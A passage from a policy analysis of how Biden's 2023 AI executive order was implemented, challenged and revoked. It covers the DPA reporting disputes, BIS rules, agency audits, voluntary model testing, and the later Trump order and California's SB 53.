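That argument had begun soon after Biden signed the order. Bullock recounts that several prominent Republican officials called the use of the DPA unlawful and people widely discussed a lawsuit. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, sued on the day BIS sent its survey, but winning that case would not have freed any company from reporting. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) explains that the foundation sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records about the decision to invoke the DPA.

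The Americans for Prosperity Foundation later asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule. In its October statement (2024), it argued that the DPA was a Korean War emergency law, that AI was not an emergency, and that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. The emergency argument is a weak reading of section 705, which authorizes industry studies without requiring the president to declare an emergency first.

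Ashley Mehra (2025) made a more careful case in *Executive Orders on AI*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. She conceded that section 705 is broad and that Biden had "plausibly" drawn his authority from it. But the section lets the president seek information for "the enforcement or administration" of the DPA, and she argued that this ties every demand to the DPA's purpose of securing critical goods and services for national defense. Earlier presidents had used the DPA for minerals, pipelines, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and she thought the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation than to production.

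Mehra also thought the order might fail in court. She pointed to the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a broadly worded law as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly meant it to. She also cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court case on a Clinton order about government purchasing, for the rule that a president must show a close connection between an order and the purposes of the statute it relies on.

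In response to earlier versions of these objections, Bullock argued that the Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties had used it for purposes far removed from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He acknowledged that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994, but he found nothing in the law that barred continuous surveys. He thought critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy, but that they had a much harder time showing it was illegal.

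Bullock's reading of the text is stronger, because section 705 expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Mehra's description of the order's purpose is also partly unfair, because the passages she cites about labeling AI content, discrimination and the displacement of workers come from the order's general statements of policy, not from the reporting clause. In the September notice, BIS justified the reports at length by the military's need for dependable AI. But BIS said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". That gives Mehra's suspicion some support, because it sounds more like regulating a product than studying an industry's capacity.

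Even Mehra did not object to every compulsory disclosure. She thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to reveal security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her dispute with Biden was largely about his stated reasons and how closely they were tied to defense.

The opponents' case counts against the claim that the order had no force. A reporting duty is worth fighting only if companies have to obey it, and the foundation, Mehra and Bullock all treated this one as a real exercise of government power. Their dispute does not show that the power was large, since it was about information and none of them claimed that BIS could block a model. It also shows a weakness in enforcement. Bullock expected that only a company subject to the rule could bring a direct challenge, and none seemed inclined to. The duty worked in 2024 with companies that were willing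 to cooperate, but the government never had to test it against an unwilling one.

### The rule for cloud providers

The order's other compulsory power came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 29 January 2024, three days after the survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security used it to propose a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and their foreign resellers to identify, monitor and report on foreign customers. It combined instructions from two presidents, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. Trump ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, and Biden added the reports on AI training.

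The White House described what the rule would require "if finalized as proposed". Drafting the rule met the order's deadline, but the draft did not bind anyone.

Commerce had still not finished the rule on identity checks for cloud customers when Biden left office. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. By then, the identity checks had been pending for more than four years.

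### After the revocation

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. Comments on the AI reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024, which left BIS just over three months to finish it before Trump revoked the order. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version soon, unless the next administration changed course.

The reporting rule was still on the government's regulatory agenda almost eight months after the revocation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed it in September 2025 among BIS's rules at the "Final Rule Stage". According to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), that label means that an agency plans to issue a final rule "or to take other final action" next, and the listing does not oblige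 the agency to do anything. BIS's plan to rescind Biden's export rule on AI chips appeared under the same heading. The entry shows that BIS had not formally dropped the reporting rule, but it is weak evidence that the Trump administration intended to make AI companies report.

The same list of highlights did not include the cloud rule. Its cloud computing entry belonged to a separate program on the security of technology supply chains.

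There is less evidence for 2026. A summary of that year's Commerce agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists neither proposal as completed, withdrawn or in progress. The summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omissions do not settle the proposals' formal status, especially that of the reporting rule, which is mainly domestic. Commerce appears to have neither finished nor publicly abandoned the two proposals, which has the same effect on companies as withdrawing them.

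The revocation on 20 January 2025 ended the instruction to keep collecting reports, but it did not remove the statutory power behind the survey. BIS had relied on authority under the DPA that Executive Order 13603 delegated to Commerce in 2012, so it could send AI developers another mandatory survey without Biden's order. Companies that had answered the January 2024 survey had no continuing duty to report, because the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

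## What the agencies did with their assignments

On 30 October 2024, a year after Biden signed the order, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every task due so far, "more than one hundred in all", on schedule. If the claim is right, Caitlin Seeley George's fear that agencies would "do the bare minimum" did not come true, at least on paper. Outside researchers confirmed much of the claim for the first six months, but far less for the rest of the year.

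### How much outsiders could confirm

Stanford HAI kept a public tracker of the 150 requirements it counted in the order. Its researchers marked a task "implemented" only if they found public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheets, such as an agency's announcement or independent reporting. They marked it "in progress" if an agency had done only part of it, if the extent of the work was unclear, or if the task needed continuing action. They marked it "not verifiably implemented" if they found no conclusive evidence, though the agency might still have done the work.

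The White House said that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due in the first 90 days. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed that 11 of them (52 percent) were fully implemented and 8 were in progress, but could not verify the other two. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 (71 percent) of the 69 requirements that were due at 180 days and that the White House said were complete.

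Agencies had done worse with earlier AI instructions. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* examined two of Trump's first-term orders and a 2020 law, and could verify that less than 40 percent of the requirements had been implemented. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the 71 percent for Biden's order covers only tasks the White House had claimed were complete, while the older figure covers all requirements.

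Some of the unconfirmed work was sensitive. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, did not publish agencies' assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure. Other tasks were almost impossible to check. The order told the State Department to "consider" new criteria for a list of skills used in visa decisions, and the White House said the department had "evaluated steps" for doing so. Stanford found no public evidence of this, but officials may consider a rule and drop it without leaving a public record.

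These audits measured whether agencies completed their tasks, and an agency could complete one without changing anything for companies. Stanford marked the cloud-computing clause as implemented once the Commerce Department published its draft rule, which never took effect. The survey that AI developers did have to answer counted only as in progress, because the order called for continuing reports.

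Stanford last updated the tracker's status data on 18 June 2024, before the 270-day and one-year deadlines. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had met all the 270-day deadlines too, but Stanford published no audit of those deadlines.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO's report, found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 by June. GAO had chosen management and hiring tasks with clear deliverables, which are easier to finish and to check. One agency finalized a framework for secure cloud services only on 27 June, so it may be too generous to say that the agencies finished on schedule.

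### Plans, staff and money

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) used public data up to 20 October 2024 to check whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans for following M-24-10, the budget office's memo on government use of AI. It found that 86 percent of the large agencies concerned had submitted a plan or a written determination about their AI use. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by Trump's 2019 order had published the plans that order required.

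The 86 percent is 30 of 35 agencies: all 24 of the major departments and agencies covered by a 1990 law on financial management, and 6 of 11 other large ones. Eight of the 30 missed the deadline, but only by weeks.

The plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards for it, and only 9 explained how they were applying those safeguards. Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named, 89 percent already had another main job. Sixty-five percent of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Ben Buchanan, a White House official, told Axios that staff had taken on the order in addition to their existing work.

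There were also signs of the minimal compliance that Seeley George had predicted. The order told the Labor Department to publish principles for employers on subjects including the risk of workers losing jobs to AI. Stanford accepted a question-and-answer page for federal contractors as meeting this requirement, but noted that the page did not mention job losses. By October the department had released a separate set of principles and best practices.

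On the whole, though, agencies did more than the minimum. They hired over 250 AI specialists and did better than they had under earlier orders. The bigger limitation was in what the order told them to produce. In *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (Axios, 2024), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said agencies had been hard at work "drawing up guidelines, memos, and reports". He meant this as praise, but a critic could cite the same output as evidence that the order was weak.

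### Safety guidance and voluntary testing

NIST's assignments dealt most directly with the work of AI developers. In April 2024 it published drafts on managing generative AI's risks and developing it securely, and by late July it had issued further frameworks, according to Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024). None of this guidance was binding on developers.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a new AI Safety Institute within NIST to help carry it out. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, study their abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements. By October the institute had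 begun testing models before release, according to the White House.

The agreements let government scientists test the models themselves instead of relying on the companies' own results, as they had to under the compulsory survey. But the agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the institute could not have forced either company to hand over a model or delay a release. They also left out other leading developers and did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

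The institute traced this work to both the order and the voluntary promises companies had made before it. The order probably helped by giving the government a reason to build a testing body quickly, but the work also depended on the companies' consent.

### The government as user and buyer

The budget office's two memos were firmer, but they bound agencies rather than companies. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required agencies to assess, test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety. M-24-18, which the White House announced in October, covered how agencies bought AI.

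Both memos were in force on 20 January 2025, but they could affect companies only through contracts. The leverage that Gary Marchant had expected was plausible, since the White House called the federal government "the largest buyer in the U.S. economy". But M-24-18 had less than four months to affect contracts before Trump revoked the order, which was too little time to show whether companies would change their products for every customer.

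### DNA, infrastructure, hiring and housing

Jason Green-Lowe had thought synthetic DNA was the one area where the order had real leverage. The White House released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. The framework included the planned condition on federal research funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, a federal health agency.

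In April 2024 the White House said the funding condition would begin 180 days after the framework, in late October, but in October it said "starting in 2025". Agencies may therefore have adopted the condition before Trump took office without yet applying it to any laboratory. Still, the condition was a substantial change for an industry that had worked under voluntary federal guidance since 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

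Homeland Security published its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure on 26 April 2024, a day early. Officials then had until 22 December to coordinate steps toward making them mandatory. The White House's October list of accomplishments included the guidelines and a new advisory board, but no mandate. No regulator is known to have imposed one before the order was revoked, so power companies and banks remained free to ignore the guidelines.

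The Labor Department published its hiring guidance for federal contractors six months early. The Department of Housing and Urban Development announced two documents, on screening tenants and advertising homes, on 2 May 2024, five days after its deadline. The White House said the housing guidance "affirms that existing prohibitions against discrimination apply" when landlords use AI.

A landlord who broke those prohibitions was liable before the guidance came out. The guidance may have made lawsuits easier to anticipate, but it created no new duty for landlords, employers or the companies that sold them software.

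### Regulators who acted anyway

Some agencies made binding decisions about AI while the order was in force, though these decisions may not have resulted from it. The best known is the Federal Communications Commission's ruling against AI-generated voices in robocalls. The FCC (2024) announced on 8 February that such voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The ruling took effect immediately and exposed callers to existing penalties.

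The timing suggests that the order did not cause the FCC's ruling. Inside Global Tech's *FCC to Consider Inquiry into AI's Effects on Illegal Robocalls and Texts* (2023) reported that FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel announced a plan to investigate AI robocalls on 23 October 2023, a week before Biden signed the order. The FCC's draft, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), followed on 25 October. The more immediate prompt for the ruling was probably a set of calls to New Hampshire voters in a voice that imitated Biden's. Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter over those calls two days before the ruling.

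The order encouraged the FCC to act against AI robocalls, which may have added some momentum, but the FCC's power to act came from Congress. The agency clarified that its current rules already covered AI voices, without writing a new rule, as the law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains.

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission required five companies to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and in March it issued a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Stanford counted both as progress under the order, but noted that the commission did not explicitly mention the order in the January inquiry.

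The White House's anniversary list also included three binding rules. The Department of Health and Human Services issued two of them. One required transparency about algorithms in certified health software, and the other required health care providers to look for discrimination in the AI tools they use. The third, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, covered algorithms that estimate home values. These rules imposed duties on private companies, but officials had proposed all three before Biden signed the order, so at most the order helped to get them finished.

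### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, along with many other Biden orders, through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). The new order directed two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and take steps to "rescind, replace, or amend" those actions as appropriate, but it did not cancel them automatically.

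Three days later, Executive Order 14179 ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's AI order. Agencies had to suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new goal of American AI dominance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The budget office had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced both of its Biden-era AI memos with new ones, which GAO describes as guiding agencies in "accelerating the use and acquisition of AI". The new memo on use kept part of Biden's policy for the government's own AI in rewritten form. It retained chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI.

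DNA screening fared worse, even though it had the clearest leverage. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by early August. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the office in June 2026 that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The White House released a policy on high-risk life-sciences research that July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, but it appears to respond to a separate instruction about oversight of dangerous research.

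The testing institute outlasted the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept voluntary testing as one of its tasks.

### A new order and a state law

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of its tasks resembled those in Biden's order. The new order told officials to develop a classified way of measuring the cyberattack abilities of AI models and to decide which ones should count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

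Participation in the 2026 framework under Trump's order is voluntary, which the Congressional Research Service warned could leave gaps. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump's order seeks more from developers than Biden's did, because it requests access to unreleased models. But it compels less, since Biden's officials could demand written answers under threat of prosecution.

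A government with a voluntary framework can still have other ways to stop a model. According to the same report, the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. That was more forceful than anything officials are known to have done under Biden's order.

California has written duties for developers into law, so a new governor could not cancel them alone, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a hundred times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act. SB 53 does not license models either, and officials still have work to do on it. In September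 2026, Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan published recommendations to the state's technology department on how to carry it out.
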